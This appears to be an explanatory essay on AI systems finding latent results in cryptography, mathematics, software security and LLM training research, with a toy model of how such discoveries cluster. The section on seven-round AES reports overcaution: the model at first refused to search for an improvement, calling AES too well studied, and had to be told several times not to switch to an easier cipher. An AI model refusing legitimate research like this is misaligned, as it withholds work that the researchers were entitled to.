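Several groups were attacking HAWK in 2026 without finding this route. On 25 June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an algorithm that would recover keys in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions were true. The algorithm disguises the public key again with a random matrix, tests whether the resulting problem is unusually easy, and repeats until it finds an easy one. This attack also relied on existing work, including a restatement of HAWK's problem that other cryptographers had published in 2025.

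Each attempt is fast, so the attack's total running time depends on how many attempts it needs. Saarinen spent two days implementing the algorithm with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. In a toy version with n = 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded, and with n = 16, none of 51 did. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption, which undercounted the cases that an attempt has to avoid. Five days after posting their paper, Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm appeared to take longer than polynomial time.

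Another group, Markus Kirschmer, Cong Ling and Ali Sadreddin, submitted a paper in February on lattice isomorphism problems and their applications to the schemes HAWK and DEFI. Its clearest success was against DEFI, while HAWK stayed in NIST's competition. Igor Semaev, who had found one of the attacks on anomalous curves in 1995, designed DEFI with Martin Feussner, and they revised it after other cryptographers broke the first version. Feussner (2024) invited attacks on the new version in *Revised Digital Signature Scheme*. Ling reported in the same thread in May 2026 that his group had broken an instance in 15 days on an ordinary computer.

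Ling also worked on the June algorithm and on a third approach, presented at the Eurocrypt 2026 conference, that potentially reduces HAWK to a shortest-vector problem in n dimensions. The day after HAWK's withdrawal, he wrote to NIST's mailing list that his group had apparently been "outpaced by AI", both in finding an attack and in checking one. He had clearly been close, but the model finished sooner, perhaps by only a few days if the other person Ducas mentioned was working independently.

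### A faster attack on seven rounds of AES

In the same project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten similar rounds. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin, and the best attacks of this type reach seven rounds.

The model built on the meet-in-the-middle technique, which works on the same principle as splitting a knapsack problem in half. The attacker first makes a large table of patterns the middle rounds can produce. She then guesses the parts of the key that affect the outer rounds, calculates the pattern each guess implies, and looks it up in the table. At one stage of the previous attack, she also had to try 256 possible values of an intermediate quantity for each guess.

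Mythos Preview found a way to compute a fingerprint of the pattern that is the same for all 256 values. Similarly, if someone adds the same unknown amount to every number in a list, the differences between the numbers don't change, so you can look them up without knowing the amount. The actual fingerprint, which the model called a Möbius Bridge, takes longer to compute than the original pattern, so the gain is less than a factor of 256 until other improvements are added. Anthropic estimates that the complete attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one.

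The attack is still impractical. The attacker needs the encryptions of about 2^105 texts she chooses, and about 2^89 operations after that. Nobody has run it in full on real seven-round AES. Anthropic ran a complete attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and measured individual parts of the full-size attack. Its researchers, who were not cryptographers, took nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct.

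Green traces the earlier attack to 2013. Cryptanalysts had already applied the technique to this cipher, so the improvement required a new idea and was not a result that had lain latent for 13 years. In its first runs, the model refused to look for an improvement on the grounds that AES was too well studied. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new and not to switch to an easier cipher.

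The model later did better against less studied ciphers. LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needs 2^98 pairs of texts and 2^86 operations, but Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 texts and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had not yet released the details when it announced the attack.

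Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key schemes than against ciphers like AES. Designers deliberately make these ciphers messy, which leaves little structure for a theorem to describe. Public-key schemes need structure for their trapdoors, and Green thinks too few people have studied the underlying problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. If Green is right, latent results are also more likely to be about public-key schemes, as most of the older breaks were.

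### Other attacks found with AI

Saarinen reported another case in which AI extended recent work by people. In 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes for recovering keys from weakened versions of McEliece's scheme. It labelled each challenge with the bits of work a crude search would take, and the highest solved by the deadline was 83. In 2026 Saarinen, working with AI tools, extended a new attack by two other cryptographers and solved the challenge labelled 252 in just over six minutes on a laptop.

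The original attack searches for certain secret directions within a set of matrices that anyone can compute from the public key. The extended version finds these directions with linear algebra instead. It works only for particular parameters and doesn't threaten the standard version of McEliece. The original attack was also new in 2026, so the waiting time between the two was well under a year.

On 30 November Anthropic published an attack that mattered to many more people, at least in theory. Its models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind NIST's new encryption and signature standards. These lattices use the same family of number systems as HAWK. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the new attack exploits the lattices' algebraic structure, which the most practical attacks on these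 standards ignore.

The algorithm's running time depends on the degree n of the number system and on the rank k, the number of components in the lattice. For a fixed k, the time grows roughly as n raised to the power log n, much more slowly than exponentially. But it grows very quickly with k, and the standards reach higher security levels by increasing k while leaving n at 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest standard version. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme.

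The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more alarmed at first. Before the paper came out, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that these problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. After it appeared, he added the qualification that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the running time grows with k (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

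CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, which run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. They use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released the refutation in October, so the waiting time was about five weeks at most. If people and AI systems keep applying new theorems this quickly, fewer will become latent results.

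### The weaknesses announced in December

On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Many readers assumed that the warning was about Anthropic's paper on lattices, published two days earlier. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was not. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse had learned of it through classified channels. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, but he said there was no immediate threat.

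Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

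This advice suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key systems, which the new standards replace, but neither company has confirmed this or said whether they both found the same weakness. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

The statement says that the weaknesses "have always existed". That is true of any mathematical flaw in a cryptographic scheme, including flaws in schemes like Rainbow that nobody could have broken without a new idea, so it doesn't mean that the mathematics needed to exploit them was already in print. Until the companies publish their methods, outsiders can't tell whether the models applied an old theorem, adapted a recent one or invented something new, and they can't work out a waiting time.

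## Whether discoveries made by AI come in clusters

If a field has many latent results, a better AI system should find a lot of them soon after its release and then fewer and fewer. Discoveries would come in clusters, with more arriving in a short period than a steady rate would produce by chance. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes this pattern with a simple equation. The paper is about improvements to AI software, but the equation applies equally well to latent results.

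### A robot that picks the low apples

Imagine a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The person is slow but can get to every apple. The robot is faster and cheaper, but it can get to only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

Here λ is the robot's reach, the share of all the apples that it can pick. x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on AI, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only the person can pick. Each exponential means that a unit of spending removes the same fraction of what is left, so every unit finds fewer apples than the one before. Spending more on the robot doesn't change the second term.

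In an invented example, a field has 1,000 latent results, and people find 2% of the remaining ones each year, or about 20. An AI system then arrives that can reach 30% of the results and finds half of the remaining reachable ones each year. With one unit of spending a year on people and one on AI, r_H is about 0.02 and r_A about 0.69. In the first year, people and AI together leave 0.98 × 0.5, or 49%, of the 300 reachable results unfound, so they find 153. People also find 14 of the other 700, for a total of 167.

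| Year | Within AI's reach at the start | Found within reach | Found beyond reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 153 | 14 | 167 |
| 2 | 147 | 75 | 14 | 89 |
| 3 | 72 | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| 4, with a new model | 224 | 114 | 9 | 123 |

In the fourth year a new model raises the reach to 50%. Without it, the total would have fallen to 31.

Running the same system again is worth less than running it the first time, because it searches a part of the stock it has already searched. Suppose AI searches alone at first. When about 21 of the 300 results it can find remain, spending on people and spending on AI find new results at the same rate, about 15 per unit of spending. From then on it makes sense to pay people instead, until a better model comes out.

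### Why the jumps may not show

Cunningham and Shetty expect the overall record to look smoother than this. Developers release new models often and keep updating the software that runs them, so reach rises in many small steps. If it rose by ten percentage points every year in the example, the yearly totals would be 69, 91, 99, 101 and 100. Reach would again get to 50%, but after the initial rise no year would stand out.

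People also use AI to speed up their own research, which spreads its effect over results that it could not have found alone. The equation also leaves out that human discoveries can bring further results within an AI system's reach. The record of discoveries could therefore look smooth even if AI were quickly using up an insight overhang.

### Four causes of a cluster

Discoveries can come in a burst even without a sudden improvement in what AI can do. One discovery can lead to others. After OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, for example, mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Several groups can also make the same discovery at about the same time because they use similar models trained on much the same literature. A company can also collect results for months and announce them all on one day.

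The dates of discovery would help to tell these causes apart, but the public record mostly contains dates of publication.

| Cause | Dates of discovery | What the results have in common |
|---|---|---|
| A new model reaches many results at once | Close together soon after the model is ready, then further apart | The same model found them, in unrelated subjects |
| One find opens others | All later than the first find | The later results use the first one |
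| Several groups use similar models | Close together in pairs or small groups | Groups that had not shared their work found the same thing |
| A company announces results in a batch | Possibly far apart | They have the same publisher and publication date |

Looking for a cause makes sense only once there is good evidence of a cluster, and a busy month that someone picks out afterwards is weak evidence. If discoveries come independently at an average of two a month, the chance of six or more in a particular month is about 1.7%, but the chance that at least one month in a year has six or more is about 18%.

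A fair count of AI discoveries includes each result only once, even if two companies publish it. It also has to account for how many problems people try. If they try ten times as many and the success rate stays the same, they will solve ten times as many, even if the AI systems haven't improved.

### The surge in software vulnerabilities

The clearest acceleration up to August 2026 was in software security. Vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that an attacker could exploit, are a useful comparison to latent results because many also go unnoticed for years in code that anyone can read. They aren't latent results themselves, because nobody has published them before someone finds them.

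| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 disclosures that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

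At the 2025 rate, people would have found about four vulnerabilities in cURL by 24 June. The actual number was 36, which is too many to be chance. The US National Vulnerability Database, which covers software of all kinds, had recorded as many vulnerabilities by early August as in all of 2025.

It is less certain how much of this is due to AI. The credits account for most of the increase in cURL and OpenSSL but for little of it in Firefox and Microsoft's products. They are also a rough guide, since 14 of the 15 for cURL name only the finder's employer, a company that uses AI for security, and not how the finder worked. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes in monthly batches, so its dates show when it fixed a flaw, not when someone found it.

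Many of the additional finds were minor. The cURL project rated 12 of the 15 that credit AI as low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. That gap may narrow, because attackers often exploit vulnerabilities months or years after disclosure.

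People were also searching harder. In April, Anthropic announced it would donate up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. The surge therefore reflects both better models and more searching, and the yearly totals don't show how much each contributed.

### Mathematics before the autumn

The evidence for mathematics was weaker at that point. Mathematicians submitted 743 combinatorics preprints to arXiv in July 2026, compared with 377 in January and an average of 368 a month in 2025. These figures measure the number of papers, and a paper may or may not contain an important discovery.

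Lists of open problems from before 2026 are a better measure, because nobody chose the problems for being easy for AI. But most of these lists are short, and people solve the problems on them slowly. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, or slightly under two a year. By August 2026 people had solved two more and half of another, and AI had contributed to one of the two and to the half. If the half counts as a whole solution, the chance of at least three solutions in that time at the old rate is about one in nine. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, the rate of solutions did not increase, and none of the 17 solutions was credited to AI.

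There are enough Erdős problems to show a clear increase in solutions in 2026. But many solutions are dated only by the year of the paper that Bloom's website cites, which may not be the year the problem was solved. The same dates show an increase in 2024, which has no obvious explanation.

Two results in the autumn of 2026 made chance a much less likely explanation. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids (Gasarch, 2026, *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*). On 20 November the news broke that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes a third prize problem, the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Aaronson (2026, *The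 stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), the computer-checkable proof is 17.4 million lines long.

At one solution every 25 years, the chance of two in a particular three-month period is about 1 in 20,000. There have been about 100 such periods since 2000, so the chance that any of them would contain two is only about 1 in 200.

### One day in October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, each about one problem or a set of related ones. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so around 9% of the attempts led to a published result. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing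 AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computation as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service.

The next day, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He added that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling whether P equals NP, the field's most famous question.

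A jump in reach is a natural explanation. An unreleased model solved problems in many unrelated subjects, with little guidance and not much computation. Ten months earlier, Aletheia had found something new on about 0.6% of the Erdős problems it tried. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the problems were different and OpenAI chose its own. Running the same model again on the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve would be a more direct test. If the apple-picking model is right, the second run should find far fewer solutions than the first, and a better AI model should then find many more.

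However, the release date makes the burst look sharper than it was. One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of OpenAI's proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, on 11 September. The manuscript's file name is dated 23 September, and OpenAI released it on 6 October. If the rumour was accurate, at least 25 days passed between the discovery and its publication.

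The other file names don't establish when the model made its discoveries. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) links to many of the manuscripts that Aaronson found most interesting. Of 13 on computer science and quantum physics, ten have file names dated 23 to 25 September, and the other three are dated 2 or 5 October. The Unique Games rumour suggests that these dates show when OpenAI finished or filed the write-ups, so the write-ups may be a batch too.

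OpenAI had also released a batch of results in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as a selection from problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. Because OpenAI chose which results to release and when, outsiders can't work out how many it was finding each month.

Rumours of AI proofs can also cause people to publish sooner. The messages to Minzer suggested that he share any results of his own immediately. The publication dates of experts like him might then reflect OpenAI's plans more than their own progress. Quanta Magazine describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result before the AI proof appeared.

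### One algorithm that speeds up dozens of others

Another October result shows how one discovery can lead to many others. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For −9, −5, 1, 3, 8 the answer is yes, because −9 + 1 + 8 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points.

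Researchers had improved both methods slightly without lowering the exponents 2 and 3, and most believed nobody could. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, includes a draft from about two years earlier that gives the reasons. Many people had tried and failed, and each problem had around 15 to 20 others equivalent to it, so a faster method for one would speed them all up.

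*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that lowers the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and that ignores the algorithm's enormous overheads. The result matters because it shows that the supposed quadratic and cubic barriers don't exist.

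The algorithm solves a different problem. It takes two families of sets, whose members all come from a small pool, and a list of pairs with one set from each family, and finds which pairs have any members in common. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into this problem. They wanted to show that it was hard, since a fast method for it would also solve the other two quickly. Claude found a fast method, so the same conversions now give fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

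If you write each set as a row of zeros and ones, you can count the members two sets share by multiplying their rows position by position and adding the results. The counts for all pairs form a large table called a matrix product. Standard fast methods calculate the whole table, but here you need only some of its entries.

Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, explain how to save work with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. To calculate p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, you set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and choose any numbers you like for x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃. For j = 1, 2 and 3, you calculate the two products

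(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) and (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ.

You then add up all six products and subtract (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). For example, suppose you want 2 × 3 + 4 × 5, which is 26, and every x and y is 1. The six products are 12, −1, 30, −3, −7 and 1, which add up to 32. Subtracting (1 + 1)(1 + 1 + 1) = 6 leaves 26.

This replaces two multiplications with seven, but the x's and y's are free, so you can choose them to make different entries of the table share six of the products. In Karingula and Lovett's arrangement, each shared product is used in k entries, where k can be as large as you like if the table is big enough. Each entry then accounts for only 6/k of the shared multiplications. The seventh product, which you subtract, belongs to a single entry, so you can skip it for every entry you don't need. By repeating this on longer rows, you can compute the entries you want with fewer operations than the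 full table has entries.

The mathematics behind this was old but still in use. In a 1982 paper containing two algorithms, Don Coppersmith used Schönhage's identity to build a method for multiplying matrices. The previous fastest method for shortest paths used the first algorithm, and Claude modified the second. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to skip unwanted entries using other identities, without success.

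Specialists therefore already had the paper, the conversions and the general strategy. They lacked the right identity and a proof that the wanted entries would share enough of the work. If this counts as an adaptation, the wait was about ten years for 3SUM and six for shortest paths, because the conversions the algorithm needs date from 2016 and 2020. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe skipping the unneeded work as the paper's new idea, so the missing step is on the border between the two categories.

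They also used existing conversions to get faster algorithms for dozens of other problems, such as finding the second-shortest route through a network and the cheapest way to turn one tree diagram into another. If you count faster algorithms, this is a large cluster in a single paper, but they all follow from one discovery. Some conversions don't help because they work in only one direction. For example, nobody yet knows how to use the new algorithm to decide faster whether any three of n points in the plane are on a line.

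### Pairs of discoveries at rival companies

Later in October, two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within about a day of each other. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". Trying every choice for n variables takes 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero.

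OpenAI announced its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n log log n / √(log n). This eventually becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of n, but only for inputs so large that the result has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every choice unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

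Anthropic posted its own algorithm on 27 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core method to 16 October, when an internal Claude model found it without human input. This was ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so Anthropic's model can't have got the idea from it. Similar models may have become able to find the same result around the same time. But the two companies may also have had the same reason to try, because the 3SUM and shortest-paths results had just refuted two other well-known hypotheses about how long problems take to solve. In that case, earlier discoveries led to later ones by changing what people thought was worth attempting.

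Another pair came on 23 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant, and OpenAI released one later the same day. The conjecture is about two numbers calculated from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. You can calculate the determinant of a large table with fairly few additions and multiplications, but Valiant conjectured that you can't do this for the permanent.

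Anthropic proved a slightly stronger lower limit on the number of operations than OpenAI did, so neither company seems to have copied the other's proof. But the two models are very unlikely to have finished on the same day, so OpenAI probably already had a proof and published it because Anthropic had published one. The cryptographic weaknesses that the two companies announced together in December may be a third pair.

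Overlaps like these could help to estimate how many results are within reach. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one company finds 40 results in a field and another finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The first company has found 40% of the second company's results, so its 40 are perhaps 40% of everything within reach, or 100 results in all. This estimate would be too low if both companies try the famous problems first, because their results would overlap more than those of two random searches. The method also requires both companies to publish everything they find.

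### How much of the October mathematics was old

The October results would be a cluster of latent results only if the mathematics behind them was already in print and needed little work. Finding old mathematics in a proof is weak evidence of this. Gasarch suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that people already know, including theorems that nobody would call latent.

For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the answer is still unclear. The 92 references in Anthropic's paper include work on tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions, and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. In one of them, from 2024, Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski proved that a conjecture about tensors and a conjecture similar to the Exponential Time Hypothesis can't both be true, so the link between the two subjects was public at least two years before the refutation.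 But a reference list doesn't show how much of the algorithm came from those papers and how much the model added. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, which should make this easier to work out.

The Unique Games proof looks much less like a latent result. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns lists of constraints that each involve two unknowns, where the value of one determines the value of the other. An example is y = x + 3 in arithmetic modulo 7. It is easy to check whether you can satisfy all the constraints, because one value determines the next. Khot conjectured that when you can't satisfy them all, it is extremely hard even to tell whether you can satisfy nearly all or hardly any.

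Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's manuscript on the evening of its release. She wrote in messages published by Aaronson, her husband, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with a lot of redundancy, so that a few random checks can detect errors. Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, and she noted that this one was neither the long code nor the short code, the two standard choices. The model built it with an elaborate recursive construction.

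Her first impression could change, since she also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it. It cites a lot of earlier work, often without explaining why that work applies, so the proof may rely on earlier results more than she could see in one evening. But if an expert who had spent years on the problem didn't recognise the central construction, a better search of published papers probably wouldn't have found it.

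Another result also seemed to break with earlier work. Aaronson says that a new method for multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n^2.25 steps instead of about n^2.37, uses a completely different approach from the earlier record-holding methods. At least some of the October burst therefore came from models that could invent new constructions, and such models could produce clusters even in a field with no latent results.

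Moshkovitz still thinks there may be another proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, based on a more natural code that uses half-spaces. If someone finds it, mathematicians can check how much of it was already in print.

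## Whether AI research has its own stock of unused results

If AI research has unused results of its own, AI systems that find them could help build better AI systems, which could then find more. In 2024, people trained language models faster by using two ideas that had been in print for years.

### An iteration from 1970 in a 2024 optimizer

To train a language model, you measure how badly it predicts the next word of a text and adjust millions or billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The optimizer is the rule for making these adjustments. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and several others developed in 2024, treats the weights between two layers as a single matrix.

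An adjustment to a matrix acts strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and the adjustment's singular values measure these strengths. In practice a few directions dominate. Muon makes all the singular values roughly equal to 1, which may help the model learn from directions that are rare but important.

Calculating the singular values at every training step would be too slow. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, suggested a method called Newton–Schulz iteration, which changes them without calculating them. You scale the matrix X so that its singular values are at most 1, then repeatedly replace it with

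(3/2)X − (1/2)XXᵀX,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. This applies the function 1.5x − 0.5x³ to every singular value x at once. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995, but a value of 0.1 needs eight steps to pass 0.99.

Jordan's group found that the values didn't have to end at exactly 1. They switched to the function 3.4445x − 4.775x³ + 2.0315x⁵, which takes 0.1 to 0.34 and then to 0.99 in two steps. With further steps, the value moves between about 0.68 and 1.13, which is close enough for training. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) report in *Modded-NanoGPT* that the iteration adds less than 2% to the training time.

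*Modded-NanoGPT* also hosts the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight processors. In October 2024, Muon cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

Bernstein and Newhouse adapted the iteration from a 2008 textbook. They learned only after posting their paper that Zdislav Kovarik had published it in 1970, and Åke Björck and C. Bowie in 1971. Bernstein sent Jordan a draft, and Jordan's group began testing versions of the iteration in an optimizer.

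The wait lasted about nine years. In 2015 David Carlson and colleagues trained neural networks with adjustments whose singular values they had equalised by a slower method, and anyone could have substituted the iteration from then on. That substitution alone would not have produced Muon, which also uses momentum, a running average of recent adjustments. In 2022 another group equalised the singular values before applying momentum, and a well-tuned standard optimizer beat their method. Jordan's group applied momentum first. They found this order and several other details by experiment, so the missing adaptation was short, but nobody could have completed it on paper.

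### How much of the NanoGPT record was old

A skip connection passes one layer's output directly to a later layer. In U-Net, a 2015 network for analysing images, skip connections link early layers to matching late ones. In November 2024 Brendan Rappazzo used the same pattern in the speedrun, and the record fell 8%, from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes. He also doubled the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments, so the skip connections may account for only part of the gain. The transformer, the design behind current language models, dates from 2017, so the two ideas had been available to combine for about seven years.

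From May 2024 to March 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 across 77 successive records, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries made training about 6.7 times as fast. Adaptations of earlier work contributed another factor of 3, and ideas that originated in the competition contributed a factor of 1.6.

These figures make the stock of unused results look larger than it was. Many of the early records came from adopting methods that researchers elsewhere already used. One of the largest gains, 30%, came from FlexAttention, a newly released tool that had not gone unused for long. The categories are also debatable. Muon counts as an original idea here, although it uses an iteration from 1970. Counting it as an adaptation would raise the factor for adaptations to about 3.8 and lower the one for original ideas to about 1.3.

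### What AI agents have added

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent experiment on a small language model for two days. His system, autoresearch, gave the agent a 630-line training program to edit and about five minutes of training to test each change. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent tried 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Applied together, the 20 changes cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

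Most of them were adjustments to existing settings. The agent also noticed that part of the model lacked a standard safeguard against overfitting. As adlrocha points out in *Auto-research*, skilled people had missed this. Cunningham and Shetty quote Karpathy as saying that the work was not yet "novel, ground-breaking 'research'". Some critics told him he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically tuning models. He replied that an agent that writes its own code and learns from earlier experiments is far more powerful.

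In the NanoGPT speedrun, AI systems had contributed to four records by April 2026. Two improved the time by only about 1% each, compared with 21% for the Muon optimizer. One of the two replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, and the other combined two operations to avoid storing an intermediate result. People shared the credit for all four records, so it isn't clear how much direction the AI systems needed.

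A larger trial provides better evidence about unused results. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 spent two weeks on a version of the competition in which contestants try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible and can change little except the optimizer and its settings. In about 10,000 runs, the agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%.

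The agents did this by combining methods that people had published, many of them within the previous few weeks. In one phase, the researchers required every idea to be new, and neither agent could improve on the starting point. When people moved ahead later in the trial, the agents caught up by using the new human ideas. One of these, Contra-Muon, became central to the record. Claude found Contra-Muon only because Claude had stopped working and the researchers had to restart it, which made it check for new submissions.

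Agents using the models of May 2026 could quickly use up recent results that nobody had yet combined. They didn't revive a forgotten method from decades earlier, and they depended on people for new material.

### Seven records of progress in algorithms

If AI had already found a large stock of improvements to algorithms, public records should have started to improve faster. As of August 2026, none of seven long-running series of these records had clearly sped up.

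| Series | What it measures | Record up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular gains since September 2025, five with credit to AI |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, which is not unusually large |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed Wikipedia file | No new record since October 2023 |
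| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program | Annual gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best solutions to a library of hard optimisation problems | Most active in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Matrix multiplication | Exponent in the best proven running time | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 |

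Only the first two series are about training neural networks, so they are the most relevant to AI development. Progress on NanoGPT may have sped up slightly in late 2025, but there had been little for most of that year, and contestants may have used AI without saying so. Gurobi's developers had not yet released a version for 2026.

One series has changed since then. The new matrix multiplication method from October has an exponent of about 2.25, an improvement about 50 times the combined gains from 2010 to August 2026. But the exponent only describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, and the methods that set earlier records were too cumbersome for real programs, so the new one won't necessarily make any model cheaper to train.

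### Why a training idea is expensive to check

A proof checker can verify an AI system's proof, and an attacker can test a recovered key by decrypting a message. Neither test depends on how the system came up with the idea. But testing an idea about training means training a model, and the result varies by chance from run to run, so the speedrun's rules require enough runs to make a lucky result unlikely.

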